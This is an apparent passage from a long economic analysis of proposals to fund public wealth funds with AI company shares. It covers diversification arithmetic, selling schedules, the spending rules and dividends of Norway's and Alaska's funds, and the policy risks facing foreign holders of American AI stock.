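None of these proposals has produced a fund. At the end of August, Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that the White House had released no details of its plans as of July, and that companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders levy as unconstitutional. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies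 unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress. That control ends in January 2027, but the bill lapses then too, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The idea is popular, though. Schena cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund.

### What a concentrated holding costs

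Suppose a share is equally likely to rise 58 percent or fall 42 percent each year. Its average return is 8 percent and its volatility is 50 percent. After one good year and one bad year, 100 becomes 100 × 1.58 × 0.58, or about 92, a loss of 4.3 percent a year. A steadier investment that is equally likely to rise 24 percent or fall 8 percent has the same average return, but its volatility is 16 percent. After one good year and one bad year, 100 becomes about 114, a gain of 6.8 percent a year.

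Median growth is the growth rate in the middle outcome, with half of all outcomes better and half worse. If m is the average return and s is the volatility, median growth is roughly

m − s²/2.

The formula follows from compounding, which makes long-run growth depend on the average of ln(1 + R), where R is one year's return. For returns that aren't too large, ln(1 + R) is close to R − R²/2. The average of R is m and the average of R² is about s², so the average of ln(1 + R) is about m − s²/2. If m is 8 percent, the formula gives −4.5 percent for a volatility of 50 percent and 6.7 percent for a volatility of 16 percent, close to the two examples.

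The table applies this to four funds that each start with 100 and have an average return of 8 percent. The six companies are of equal size, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.6.

| What the fund holds | Volatility | Median growth per year | Median value after 20 years | Chance of ending below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI company, volatility 50% | 50% | −4.5% | 41 | 66% |
| Six AI companies, volatility 50% each | 41% | −0.3% | 94 | 51% |
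| Six AI companies, volatility 35% each | 29% | 3.9% | 219 | 27% |
| A broad share portfolio | 16% | 6.7% | 383 | 3% |

The average value after 20 years is about 495 in every row, but the volatile funds reach it only because of a few very large gains. A state gets only one of the possible outcomes, so it should care a lot about the median.

Holding shares in six AI companies is better than holding shares in one, but adding more would help little because AI companies tend to rise and fall together. Even with hundreds of companies like those in the second row, median growth would be only 0.5 percent. The third row is closer to what would happen if Microsoft and Alphabet gave shares too, since large companies with several businesses tend to be steadier. For the fund in the second row to match the broad portfolio's median growth, its shares would have to return 15 percent a year on average. AI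 shares have recently done much better than that, but a fund can't count on such returns for 20 years.

### How fast to sell

The first sales remove the most risk. Suppose the fund in the second row sells half of its AI shares and buys the broad portfolio, which has a correlation of 0.8 with those shares. Its median growth rises from −0.3 to 4.3 percent a year. Selling the other half adds only 2.4 points. If the fund sold the first half at a 10 percent discount, it would lose 5 percent of its value and make that up through faster median growth in a little over a year. The same discount on the second half would take about two years to recover.

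How long the sale takes depends on how many shares already trade. Suppose half a percent of a company's free float changes hands each day, and the fund does a tenth of the selling to avoid pushing the price down much. It then sells about 12.5 percent of the float a year, and the float grows as it sells. Anthropic's float was about 7.5 percent of the company in early December, so a 5 percent stake would take about four years to sell. If lock-ups expired and 60 percent of the shares traded, it would take eight months. After a 50 percent levy, the old shares would be half of the company, so with 60 percent of them trading, the float would be 30 percent and the Treasury would need about eight years to sell its stake.

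Even slow sales of that size would move prices. A fund worth $7 trillion is three times as large as Norway's, and other investors would have to buy all its shares. They owned the same shares before the levy, but they were $7 trillion richer then. Buying the shares back would leave a larger fraction of their wealth in AI than before, so they would probably want a lower price. Index funds would buy some of the shares automatically as the free float grew.

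A state that took OpenAI shares today probably couldn't start selling until the company had listed and a lock-up had expired.

A sale by the state could also frighten buyers. CFA Institute (2026) argues that American government stakes in AI and chip companies attract private money because investors read them as a signal, so a sale could deter it. The government also often knows more than the market. In June 2026 American export controls kept two of Anthropic's models offline for most of the month, and OpenAI delayed a launch at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. If officials sold shares a week before a decision like that, the buyers would feel cheated. Suppose a share is normally worth 100, but 60 if new restrictions are coming. If buyers see a one-in-four chance that the state is selling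 for that reason, they'll pay only 90.

Publishing a schedule in advance would mostly keep investors from treating the fund's sales as a signal about the company, since sales made every month regardless of the news don't reflect the fund's view of it. The US Treasury sold most of its 27 percent stake in the bank Citigroup under prearranged trading plans in 2010, and sold the rest by the end of that year.

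The harder problem is that officials will be tempted to delay selling. If a government had sold Anthropic shares at February's valuation of $380 billion, the price would have nearly quadrupled by November, and opponents would have criticized the sale. Officials who hold on to shares that later crash can blame the market. A fixed selling rule protects them from this pressure, and the arithmetic above suggests selling about half the shares quickly and the rest slowly.

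The Fulcrum describes OpenAI's plan as an orderly sale over ten years, after which the fund would end. The Next Web's account of the talks mentions no such schedule. If the fund sold the same number of shares each year, it would still hold half of them after five years, and in that time their price could rise and crash. If it spent the proceeds as they came in, nothing would be left for later generations. Winston Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, argues for reinvesting the proceeds so that they become lasting public capital.

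### Why oil funds are an imperfect model

Norway, which supporters of an AI fund often cite, sold its oil and invested the cash in small stakes in thousands of companies. A fund that kept all of its AI shares would resemble an oil fund that held only shares in Equinor, Norway's national oil company.

Oil is easier to sell than shares in a few companies. Norway can't move the world oil price much, and nobody takes its sales as a bad sign, because selling oil is what oil states do. A fund paid in AI shares could put off selling them indefinitely.

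The Hoover Institution raises a different objection, that a levy on AI companies' shares could make founders and investors less willing to innovate. Oil stays in the ground whatever the government does, but AI companies are valuable only if private firms keep innovating. This is a much bigger concern for a 50 percent levy that applies to later share issues than for a voluntary gift of 5 percent.

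Another reason to keep the shares is that they may insure American workers against lost pay. Holding on to oil would instead add to a risk that Norway already has, because when oil is expensive, Norway's economy does well and its oil fund isn't badly needed.

### The case for keeping the shares

American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect. Suppose AI cuts that by a quarter, or $3 trillion a year, while AI shares rise by 150 percent, as in the earlier example of displacement. The Sanders fund would then be worth $17.5 trillion, and a 5 percent payout would replace 29 percent of the lost pay. If the fund had moved everything into a broad portfolio that rose by 20 percent, the payout would replace only 14 percent. The $800 billion fund would replace about 3 percent even if it kept every share. A 5 percent gift of shares is therefore too small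 to insure American workers, whatever the managers do.

The median growth formula leaves out this benefit, because it treats a dollar in a boom that takes people's jobs the same as a dollar at any other time. But a fund can get this insurance without keeping the donated shares. A fund that swapped a single developer's shares for a wide range of AI shares, including chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea, would still profit if AI succeeded. In the example, its volatility would fall from 50 to 39 percent and its median growth would rise from −4.5 to 0.5 percent. It should make that swap as soon as it can. How much AI stock to hold after that depends on how AI affects wages, which nobody knows well.

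Votes are another reason to keep the shares, and for Sanders they matter at least as much as the money. He wants the public to be able to block decisions that would hurt people, and each sale would weaken that power. The levy would give the state half the votes in each company, while a 5 percent gift would give it little influence. A fund that keeps shares for their votes has to accept the full risk of a concentrated portfolio, and a government that wants to slow AI down will sometimes vote for decisions that reduce its own fund's value.

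The last argument for keeping the shares is that selling them at a discount gives away public money. This is a good reason not to sell $7 trillion of shares in one year, but a poor reason to hold them for decades, because even a 10 percent discount costs less than bearing the extra risk for a few years.

### Baker's objection, and taxing every company instead

The economist Dean Baker, who usually agrees with Sanders, rejects the scheme in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. He argues that AI is probably in a massive bubble. At its peak, Nvidia was worth about 20 percent of American GDP, while Microsoft never reached 6 percent in the technology boom of the late 1990s. He also doubts that AI is destroying many jobs, because productivity growth had been very weak for two quarters, though he concedes that quarterly figures are erratic. And he thinks it would be reckless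 to give any president, Trump in particular, a direct say in running companies.

The comparison with Microsoft is a warning sign but doesn't prove there is a bubble, since Nvidia sells chips to the whole world and its profits are far larger than Microsoft's were. If Baker is right about the bubble, the state should still accept the shares, because they cost it nothing, but sell them quickly. His claim that the fund would pass more money to billionaires such as Elon Musk applies to a fund that buys shares at the market price, whereas under the Sanders bill the fund would get shares without paying and be banned from rescuing failing AI companies. Baker's objection is stronger against a state that keeps its shares and comes to depend on the payouts, because it would be under pressure to rescue the industry in a crash.

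Baker would also collect shares, but from every company. If the corporate tax rate were 25 percent, each company would hand over non-voting shares equal to a quarter of its stock. The state would get a quarter of whatever the company paid its owners, and a company couldn't hide profits from the state without also hiding them from its other shareholders. The fund would be diversified from the start, though less so than a global index. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight large technology companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Micron, make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500's value.

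A government could also collect ordinary tax in cash and invest it in shares around the world. The fund would then have no concentrated holding to sell, no lock-ups, and no need to worry about how investors interpret its sales. A tax on all profits would also reach insurers, retailers and other firms that gain from using AI, which a levy on AI companies would miss. But the money would arrive slowly. According to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, OpenAI expected to lose roughly $14 billion in 2026, so a profits tax would raise nothing from it that year, while a gift of 5 percent of its shares would be worth $42.6 billion on paper. If AI took people's jobs within a few years, a tax-funded fund might still be very small.

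Companies have good reasons to prefer giving shares to paying a higher tax rate. Giving shares uses none of the cash they need for data centres, and it can cost shareholders less. At today's federal rate of 21 percent, a company that earns 100 before tax keeps 79. If the rate rose to 26 percent, it would keep 74, or 6.3 percent less, while giving away 5 percent of the shares would cost the other owners 5 percent. New share awards to staff would also dilute the state's stake over time, but they would not reduce the percentage of profit taken in tax.

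Stock is an especially cheap way to pay if the company's managers think it's overpriced. If OpenAI were worth half of its March valuation, its $42.6 billion gift would cost its owners only $21.3 billion. Universal Asset Owners suggests that a government stake might also support the share price before a listing. There is a political benefit too, as Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* points out, because a small slice of equity may cost a company less than strict regulation, an antitrust case or a forced break-up.

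## Spending rules and dividends in Norway and Alaska

The amount a state takes out of its fund each year limits what the fund can safely own, whether the fund started with oil money or donated shares. The fund in the earlier example holds six AI companies, with an average return of 8 percent and a volatility of 40.8 percent. Half the squared volatility is 8.3 percent, so its median growth is 8 − 8.3, or −0.3 percent a year, before any payout. If the state takes out 4 percent a year, the fund's median value halves in about 16 years. With the same average return and payout, the median value of a broad share portfolio would still grow by 2.7 percent a year.

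*The optimal spending rate versus the expected real return* (Aase and Bjerksund, 2021) shows that spending the average return after inflation eventually empties a fund that gets no new money, even though the rule seems to leave the original sum alone. When spending equals the average return, median growth is −s²/2, where s is volatility. With the 11.1 percent volatility of Norway's fund, that is −0.6 percent a year, and the median value halves in a little over 110 years. For the six AI companies it is −8.3 percent, and the value halves in about eight years. A state with a less volatile portfolio can therefore spend closer to its full average return without shrinking the fund's median value.

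### Norway's rule

All of the Norwegian state's net income from oil and gas goes into its fund, and only Parliament can decide to withdraw money. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*, transfers to the budget should, over time, match the real return that the government expects the fund to earn. The government estimated that return at 4 percent in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. At the fund's September 2026 value, the difference between the two rates is about 220 billion kroner a year.

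The words "over time" give the government a lot of freedom. If the fund's value changes sharply, the government spreads the change in spending over several years. It can also spend more in a recession and less in a boom. The rule applies to the structural deficit, which is the gap between the state's spending and its non-oil income after removing the effects of the business cycle and one-off items. When a recession cuts tax revenue and raises spending on unemployment benefits, the government can cover the difference from the fund and still keep to the rule.

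Norway sends the money through the budget for two reasons. The first is that if every Norwegian got a cheque whenever oil was expensive, people would spend most when the economy was already busy. The Norwegian government's *Norway's fiscal framework* explains that temporary oil income has caused short booms and painful adjustments in many countries. The second is that Parliament can choose each year between schools, defence and lower taxes. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg defended the rule in August 2026, arguing that it had always been a rule for using the money and that the aim was the welfare of Norwegians, not the largest possible fund. Skurdal (2026) agreed in *Må komme alle til gode*, an editorial in the left-wing newspaper Klassekampen, because public spending spreads the wealth beyond business owners and the biggest cities.

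The drawback is that the budget comes to depend on the fund. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the fund's share of state spending rose from 21.5 percent in 2024 to 26.8 percent in the 2026 proposal. If the fund lost 35 percent, as in the 2025 stress test of an AI correction, and Parliament immediately cut withdrawals in proportion, it would have to find savings or new taxes worth about 9 percent of the budget. The ministry therefore thinks withdrawals in normal years should be only about 2.7 percent of the fund, which it estimates would bring the average to 3 percent once bad years are included. The proposal for 2027 was 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7 percent, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026), and the budget deal in November added 7.4 billion, according to its *Budsjettavtalen* (2026).

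For now, this rule puts almost no pressure on the portfolio. Under the 2026 budget, the state would pay 521 billion kroner of oil revenue into the fund and withdraw 452 billion, so the fund would take in more than it paid out even before counting 461 billion in interest and dividends. It can therefore get through a crash without selling shares to pay for public services. A fund without oil revenue couldn't, especially if it held AI shares, many of which pay small dividends or none. If its dividends came to 0.5 percent of its value and the state withdrew 3 percent, it would have to sell 2.5 percent of its assets every year, whatever the price.

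### How Alaska's fund works

Alaska created its fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, which requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the fund's principal. The state can invest the principal but not spend it. The fund's income goes into a second account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), the state agency that manages the money, gives these balances for 30 June 2026:

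| Part of the fund | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Principal | 59.4 |
| Gains on the principal that the fund hasn't yet realised | 14.4 |
| Earnings reserve, set aside for the next yearly withdrawal | 4.0 |
| Earnings reserve, other realised income | 10.6 |
| Earnings reserve, gains not yet realised | 3.5 |
| Total | 91.9 |

Each year Alaska's legislature may take 5 percent of the fund's average value over the first five of the last six fiscal years, so the newest value in the average is already a year old when the money goes out. The withdrawal was $3.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026 and is $4.0 billion in the current one, or about 4.4 percent of the fund's June value. The withdrawal provides more than 60 percent of the state's unrestricted revenue, which the legislature can spend on anything, according to APFC's *Alaska Celebrates the Permanent Fund's First 50 Years*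 (2026).

A state that takes out 5 percent of its fund every year needs to earn at least 5 percent more than inflation to keep the fund's value. The trustees have set that target, and APFC's *Committed to Alaskans* explains that it also guides the choice of assets. The mix for the year from July 2026, which APFC (2026) published in May, is 34 percent listed shares, 20 percent bonds, 17 percent private equity, 10 percent property, 9 percent private loans and infrastructure, 8 percent hedge-fund strategies that aim to move independently of the stock market, and 2 percent cash and short-term opportunities. Norway expects its fund to earn 3 percent above inflation, so it can rely on listed shares and ordinary bonds. Alaska's higher target pushes it to hold more than a third of its fund in assets that might return more but are slow to sell.

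Results so far are mixed. The fund returned 12.42 percent in the last fiscal year and 9.02 percent a year over the ten years to December 2025, above its ten-year target of 8.20 percent. But APFC's *Monthly Performance Report* (2026) shows a return of only 6.71 percent a year over the five years to April 2026, below a target that high inflation had raised to 9.52 percent. Over those five years, annual withdrawals of 5 percent exceeded the fund's return after inflation.

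Some Alaskan lawmakers would rather put the whole Alaska Permanent Fund in a low-cost S&P 500 fund. A consultant from Callan, which advises the Permanent Fund, told them in February that this would be "irresponsible", partly because seven closely related technology companies make up about a third of the index (KMXT, *Alaska Permanent Fund's performance compares favorably to peers, evaluators tell lawmakers*, 2026). If Alaska's listed shares contain the same proportion of technology as Norway's, technology makes up about 11 percent of the whole fund, less than half the Norwegian figure. Alaskans would then have less insurance against AI than Norwegians, though the fund's private equity may include some AI companies.

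Alaska's two accounts constrain its portfolio in a way that Norway's fund doesn't face, because a gain becomes spendable only when the fund sells the asset. If the fund needs $4 billion from shares that have tripled, it has to sell $6 billion of them, since two thirds of the sale price is gain. The other $2 billion, which is what it originally paid, goes back into the principal. If the shares have risen only 10 percent, it has to sell $44 billion. The managers can buy listed shares back the next day, so selling them costs only some trading expenses, but they can't do that with a private company or an office block.

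### The dividend after the 2016 veto

Alaska paid its first dividend, $1,000 for each resident, in 1982. The formula in state law adds up the fund's realised income over five years, takes 21 percent of the total and pays out half of that. If income came to $25 billion over five years, 600,000 people would share about $2.6 billion and get almost $4,400 each.

By 2016 the oil price had collapsed and Alaska had a large deficit. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and residents got $1,022 each. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the legislature must appropriate the dividend every year, like any other spending. The formula is still in the law, but in practice it no longer determines the dividend. The legislature set the 2017 dividend at $1,100 in its budget (Hughes 2017, *PFD amount announced*) and has chosen the amount itself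 ever since.

The 5 percent withdrawal began in the 2019 fiscal year and pays for both public services and dividends, which now compete for the same money. The $1,000 dividend in 2025 cost $685 million, compared with $1.4 billion for the education department and $1.1 billion for the health department, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). That would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than both departments together. The legislature chose $1,000, the smallest dividend in the programme's history after adjusting for inflation.

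The Juneau Empire also found that dividends since 2020 had been larger in election years. They were $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2026 dividend, in another election year, is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reported that nearly 600,000 people receive it. The total cost is therefore about $720 million, or 18 percent of the year's withdrawal.

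Cutting a dividend takes the same amount from everyone, so it works like a tax that falls hardest on the poor. A family of four that loses $2,000 a person loses a fifth of its income if it earns $40,000 and 2 percent if it earns $400,000. This is Keithley's main complaint in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* (2026). He campaigns for a larger dividend and argues that the cuts spare wealthy residents, people from out of state and oil companies from paying taxes. He supports giving residents half of each withdrawal, as a legislative working group recommended in 2021, which would be $2 billion for the current year, or more than $3,300 each.

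Even a half share would be a compromise. Keithley calculates that it would cost about 29 percent less than the statutory formula between 2028 and 2036, so the formula would take about 70 percent of each withdrawal. Alaska's legislature could not pay that and maintain services without a new tax, and the state has no income tax or sales tax. This is a warning for designers of an AI fund that ordinary law does little to protect a dividend formula once the state needs the money.

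### The spendable account and the plan to merge

In 2023 observers warned that the earnings reserve could run out within four years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year, but withdrawals still exceed earnings*. Withdrawals had exceeded earnings in four of the previous five years. The warning now looks too pessimistic, since the fund realised $8.2 billion of income in the last fiscal year, about twice the withdrawal. But the legislature also skipped the yearly transfer of about $1.5 billion from the reserve to protect the principal from inflation, so the principal lost about 2.5 percent of its purchasing power that year, not counting new royalties.

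A long slump could still empty the account. If the fund realised no gains and received no interest or dividends, the $10.6 billion would cover fewer than three withdrawals after the current one. If interest and dividends brought in $1.5 billion a year, the money would last about four years. The state would then lose most of its flexible revenue at once, while still owning a fund worth perhaps $60 billion that it couldn't legally spend.

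The trustees support a constitutional amendment that would merge the fund's two accounts. APFC (2025) argues that this would make inflation protection automatic and state revenue steadier, while the legislature would keep control of dividends. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, whom Alaskans elected governor in November, also wants to amend the fund's constitutional provision. An amendment needs the approval of two thirds of each house of the legislature and then a majority of voters.

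Keithley opposes merging the accounts without other changes, because the state could then keep withdrawing in years when earnings fall short and eat into money that the constitution now protects. He would accept a merger that also guaranteed the dividend and capped state spending. He has a point about the incentive, but a withdrawal of 5 percent of average value shrinks as the fund shrinks, so it can't empty the fund by itself. However, a legislature could take more than 5 percent, because the present limit is only an ordinary law. An amendment that merged the accounts without putting the limit in the constitution would remove Alaska's only firm limit on withdrawals.

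### Both rules in a boom and in a crash

Suppose two funds have each been worth 100 for years and now hold 70 in shares and 30 in bonds. One follows Alaska's rule and the other Norway's. Citizens earn wages of 20 a year, worth 400 at a 5 percent discount rate, the same outside wealth as in the earlier examples.

In the first future, shares triple during the first year, raising each fund to 240, and wages fall by a quarter, or 5 a year, and stay at that level. In the second, shares halve, reducing each fund to 65, and wages don't change. After the first year, each fund earns the real return that its rule assumes, 5 percent for Alaska and 3 percent for Norway. Norway has no fixed timetable for adjusting its spending, so the table assumes that Parliament moves spending to 3 percent of the fund's new value in five equal steps, starting in the second year.

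| Year | Boom: Alaska's payout | Boom: Norway's payout | Crash: Alaska's payout | Crash: Norway's payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

In the boom, citizens lose 25 in wages over the five years. Alaska's rule pays them an extra 8.7 and Norway's an extra 8.4, so about two thirds of the loss goes uncovered even though the funds gain 140. Alaska's payout doesn't change at all for the first two years. If Alaska instead paid 5 percent of the previous year's value, people would get an extra 7 a year from the second year on, more than they lost. The funds gain enough in this future to cover the lost wages, but the spending rules hold back most of the money until later.

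In the crash, averaging helps by delaying cuts to payouts. A rule without averaging would cut Alaska's payout from 5 to 3.25 in the second year, and schools and clinics would have to absorb the cut at once. With averaging, the payout is still 3.9 after five years. But payouts stay above what the funds earn, so Alaska's fund shrinks from 65 to about 60 and Norway's to about 63. The table assumes that Alaska can always pay, which would depend on how much was left in the earnings reserve.

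A shorter averaging period would raise payouts faster in the boom but also cut them faster in the crash. No averaging period avoids both slow increases and fast cuts, because the payout depends only on the value of the fund. For the same fund value, citizens would receive the same amount in a boom whether they were losing their jobs or doing well.

### What a national dividend would amount to

Alaska's dividend is a popular model for an American AI fund, but Alaska has a large fund and few people.

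| Fund | Value per resident | Payout rate | Payout per resident a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund, $2.3 trillion | $410,000 | 3% | $12,300 |
| Alaska's fund, $91.9 billion | $124,000 | 5% | $6,200 |
| The Sanders fund, $7 trillion | $20,600 | 4% | $820 |
| A 5 percent gift from large AI companies, $800 billion | $2,400 | 4% | $94 |

A 4 percent payout from the Sanders fund is more cautious than the 5 percent that the senator's office promises, but still high for a fund whose only asset is a half stake in one industry. It would pay out $280 billion a year, or about $820 for each of 340 million people. Paying everyone $1,000 a month at that rate would require a fund of $102 trillion, more than 14 times as large.

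If AI put 10 million Americans out of work, paying the same $280 billion only to them would give each $28,000 a year. A dividend for everyone is simple and hard to cheat, but it is weak insurance against lost wages because the money is also split among people who haven't lost any. Norway's approach is closer to insurance, because a government budget can pay for unemployment benefits and retraining when people need them.

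### Payouts tied to wages

Norway already has a weak form of this. When wages fall, so does tax revenue, and the fund fills the gap. The 2026 budget projected 1,560 billion kroner in taxes from the mainland economy, which excludes oil. If AI reduced that by a fifth, the state would need an extra 312 billion a year. In the boom above, Norway's fund would grow to about 49,000 billion, and 3 percent of it would easily cover both that and the existing withdrawals. If shares instead halved as taxes fell, total withdrawals would be 6.7 percent of the remaining fund. The ministry would also have to judge whether the lost tax was a temporary slump, which the rule allows for, or a permanent change, which the rule counts in full, and nobody would know which it was early in a displacement.

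A more direct version would pay out extra money whenever total wages fell well below their trend. In the example, replacing half of the lost wages would cost 2.5 a year on top of the ordinary payout. After a boom that took the fund to 240, it could cover this by selling about 1 percent of its assets a year, and selling the AI shares first would bring them back towards their intended weight. If shares halved while wages also fell, Alaska's fund would have to pay 7.5 a year out of 65. Even if it earned 5 percent a year, it would be empty in less than 12 years.

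Ordinary recessions are the more common danger, since wages and shares often fall together in them. *Withdrawals from the GPFG and potential trade-offs*, a note by staff at Norges Bank Investment Management, simulated what happens if Norway's withdrawals follow the needs of the economy. The risk of using up the fund's real value was negligible over a few years but rose substantially over the long term. According to the pensions magazine IPE, the staff suggested a compromise in which withdrawals still rise in bad times but the government aims to reduce the deficit gradually. A wage-linked payout could work the same way, with smaller ordinary payouts in the years after each emergency.

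The fund could instead pay extra only when wages are below trend and its own value is well above its five-year average. It would then pay quickly in the boom described above and pay nothing extra in most recessions. But people would also get nothing extra if AI took their jobs and AI shares crashed too, which is when they would be worst off. Parliament would have to decide in advance whether to protect the fund or the workers in that case, because a government in such a crisis would almost certainly spend the money.

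The size of the sales is a bigger problem for a fund that holds donated shares. If the Sanders fund had risen to $17.5 trillion and had to replace half of a $3 trillion yearly loss in American wages, it would need $1.5 trillion a year. Selling an eighth of the free float each year, as assumed earlier, could raise about $1.3 trillion in the first year, and every buyer would know that the fund had to sell. The bill would also forbid any payout that requires a sale. A fund meant to replace lost wages should therefore hold its AI shares in many companies that are easy to sell, with enough bonds to cover at least the first year's payments.

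Paying people who have lost out because of AI also requires deciding who they are. In ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*, Joseph Blasi, an expert on employee ownership at Rutgers University, proposes that state and national AI funds pay those most affected first. Legislatures would define who counts, the best-paid tenth of workers in each state would get nothing, and recipients would do some weekly work for local non-profits. Payments would go first to retirees whose jobs AI had affected, then to workers close to retirement, then to young children as a starting stake. The evidence so far suggests that the losses are falling mostly on people at the start of their careers, whom this order initially leaves out. It would also be hard to prove that a particular job disappeared because of AI. A rule based only on how far someone's pay has dropped would be easier to run and would help people whatever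 the cause.

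## The risk of holding AI shares in another country

A fund outside the United States can pay its citizens out of AI profits only if American law allows it, and those citizens have no vote on that law. The United States makes up slightly more than half of the benchmark of Norway's fund, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026). American shares alone were 38.8 percent of the fund early in the year, according to Pension Pulse's *Norway's GPFG Gains 15.1% in 2025* (2026). At the fund's September value, that is about $890 billion. IPE reported that the eight largest shareholdings, all technology companies, made up 20 percent of the whole fund at the end of 2025.

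### What a foreign government can do

| Measure | Real case | Effect on the foreign owner |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on dividends | The United States takes 30 percent of dividends paid to foreigners unless a treaty or exemption lowers the rate | Loses part of each dividend |
| End of a tax exemption | Section 899, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 and Congress later dropped | Would have lost up to half of each dividend |
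| Limit on foreign ownership | A Dubai state company gave up American port terminals in 2006 after protests in Congress | Has to sell, and buyers know it |
| New shares for the state | The US government took 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel in 2025 | Owns a smaller part of the company |
| Freeze | Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022 | Still owns the assets but can't use them |
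| Confiscation | The United States seized the German company Bayer's American business in 1918 and sold it | Loses the asset |

Taxes are the mildest of these measures. Section 892 of the US tax code exempts foreign governments and their wealth funds from tax on dividends and other passive income. Linklaters' *Section 899* (2025) explains that the House bill would have removed this exemption for any country with "unfair foreign taxes", such as a tax on digital services. The tax on dividends would have risen by 5 percentage points a year, to at most 50 percent, and the bill was meant to override tax treaties.

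If the American shares in Norway's fund pay dividends of 1.2 percent, they bring in about $10.7 billion a year. A 50 percent American tax on those dividends would take $5.4 billion, or 0.23 percent of the fund's value. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, and foreigners generally owe no American tax on gains from selling shares, so the tax would matter little for AI holdings today. It would matter more once those companies stopped building data centres and paid out their profits. On a 5 percent dividend, the same tax would take 2.5 percent of the holding's value every year.

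Section 899 also shows how a fund can suffer for its own country's tax decisions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Treasury Deal Kills ‘Revenge Tax’ That Spooked Wall Street* (2025), the US Treasury asked Congress to drop the provision after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from some taxes. Foreign funds kept their US tax exemption because other governments gave up revenue.

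### A levy paid in new shares

Suppose an American AI company has 10,000 shares and a foreign fund owns 150 of them, or 1.5 percent, about the same proportion that Norway's fund owns of the world's listed shares. The US government then makes the company issue 10,000 new shares to the state. The fund still has 150 shares, but they are now only 0.75 percent of the total. The company receives nothing for the new shares, so if it is worth $1 trillion, the fund's stake falls from $15 billion to $7.5 billion. American shareholders lose the same percentage, but Americans as a group get that value back through the state, while the foreign fund's citizens get nothing back.

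Intel's case was much milder. EnkiAI's *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes* gives the price as $8.9 billion, although the government paid with grants it had already awarded to the company. A 1.5 percent stake in Intel would have been diluted to 1.35 percent.

Senator Sanders's 50 percent levy would work like the first example. The bill exempts no shareholders, and it covers "any corporation or partnership" with enough AI income, whatever its nationality. Read literally, that would include TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, whose chips go into AI data centres. But a U.S. Senate summary describes the targets as the largest AI companies in America. The bill also has a rule for American companies that move abroad, which would hardly be needed if foreign companies already owed the levy. Under that rule, a company would generally still count as American if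 its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. A foreign fund should therefore expect the levy to apply to its American holdings, but it is unclear whether its other holdings would be covered.

Sanders's office put the new fund's value at $7 trillion, which is what the existing owners would lose. If Norway's fund owned 1.28 percent of every covered company, as it does of Nvidia, it would lose about $90 billion, or 4 percent of its value. Its actual loss would be somewhat lower because some of those companies weren't listed.

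The bill could also reduce the value of the shares the fund had left. The state's directors could pursue goals such as worker welfare even against the financial interests of other owners. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that the levy would override company rules on issuing shares, so foreign owners couldn't vote against it. Another clause would bar any entity engaged in any other business from holding an AI company. The clause sets no minimum size for a holding, so courts might have to decide whether a wealth fund that also owns office buildings would have to sell its AI shares.

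The bill has little chance of becoming law soon, but a levy can cost foreign owners money before it passes. If investors see a one-in-ten chance of losing half of a company, its shares should trade about 5 percent lower.

### Norges Bank's scenarios

In its letter of 1 September 2026, Norges Bank estimated that a severe geopolitical upheaval could cost the fund 30 to 40 percent of its value, or 6,600 to 8,800 billion kroner at the September value. The estimate comes from the same yearly stress tests as the AI correction. The 2022 scenario was a major conflict that fragmented the world economy. In the 2023 test, cooperation between two large blocs broke down, and in the 2024 test, the world split into several blocs. The 2025 test added more tariffs and retaliation. The later tests also include limits on foreign investment and weaker public finances, which permanently lower company profits.

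Any investor with the same portfolio would suffer these losses, so they don't show what would happen if a government singled out Norway. A freeze on the fund's American assets alone would cut off about half of its money.

The bank warns that the fund's size leaves very little room to sell quickly in a crisis. Selling a 1.5 percent stake would take 30 trading days, or six weeks, at the pace assumed earlier for donated shares.

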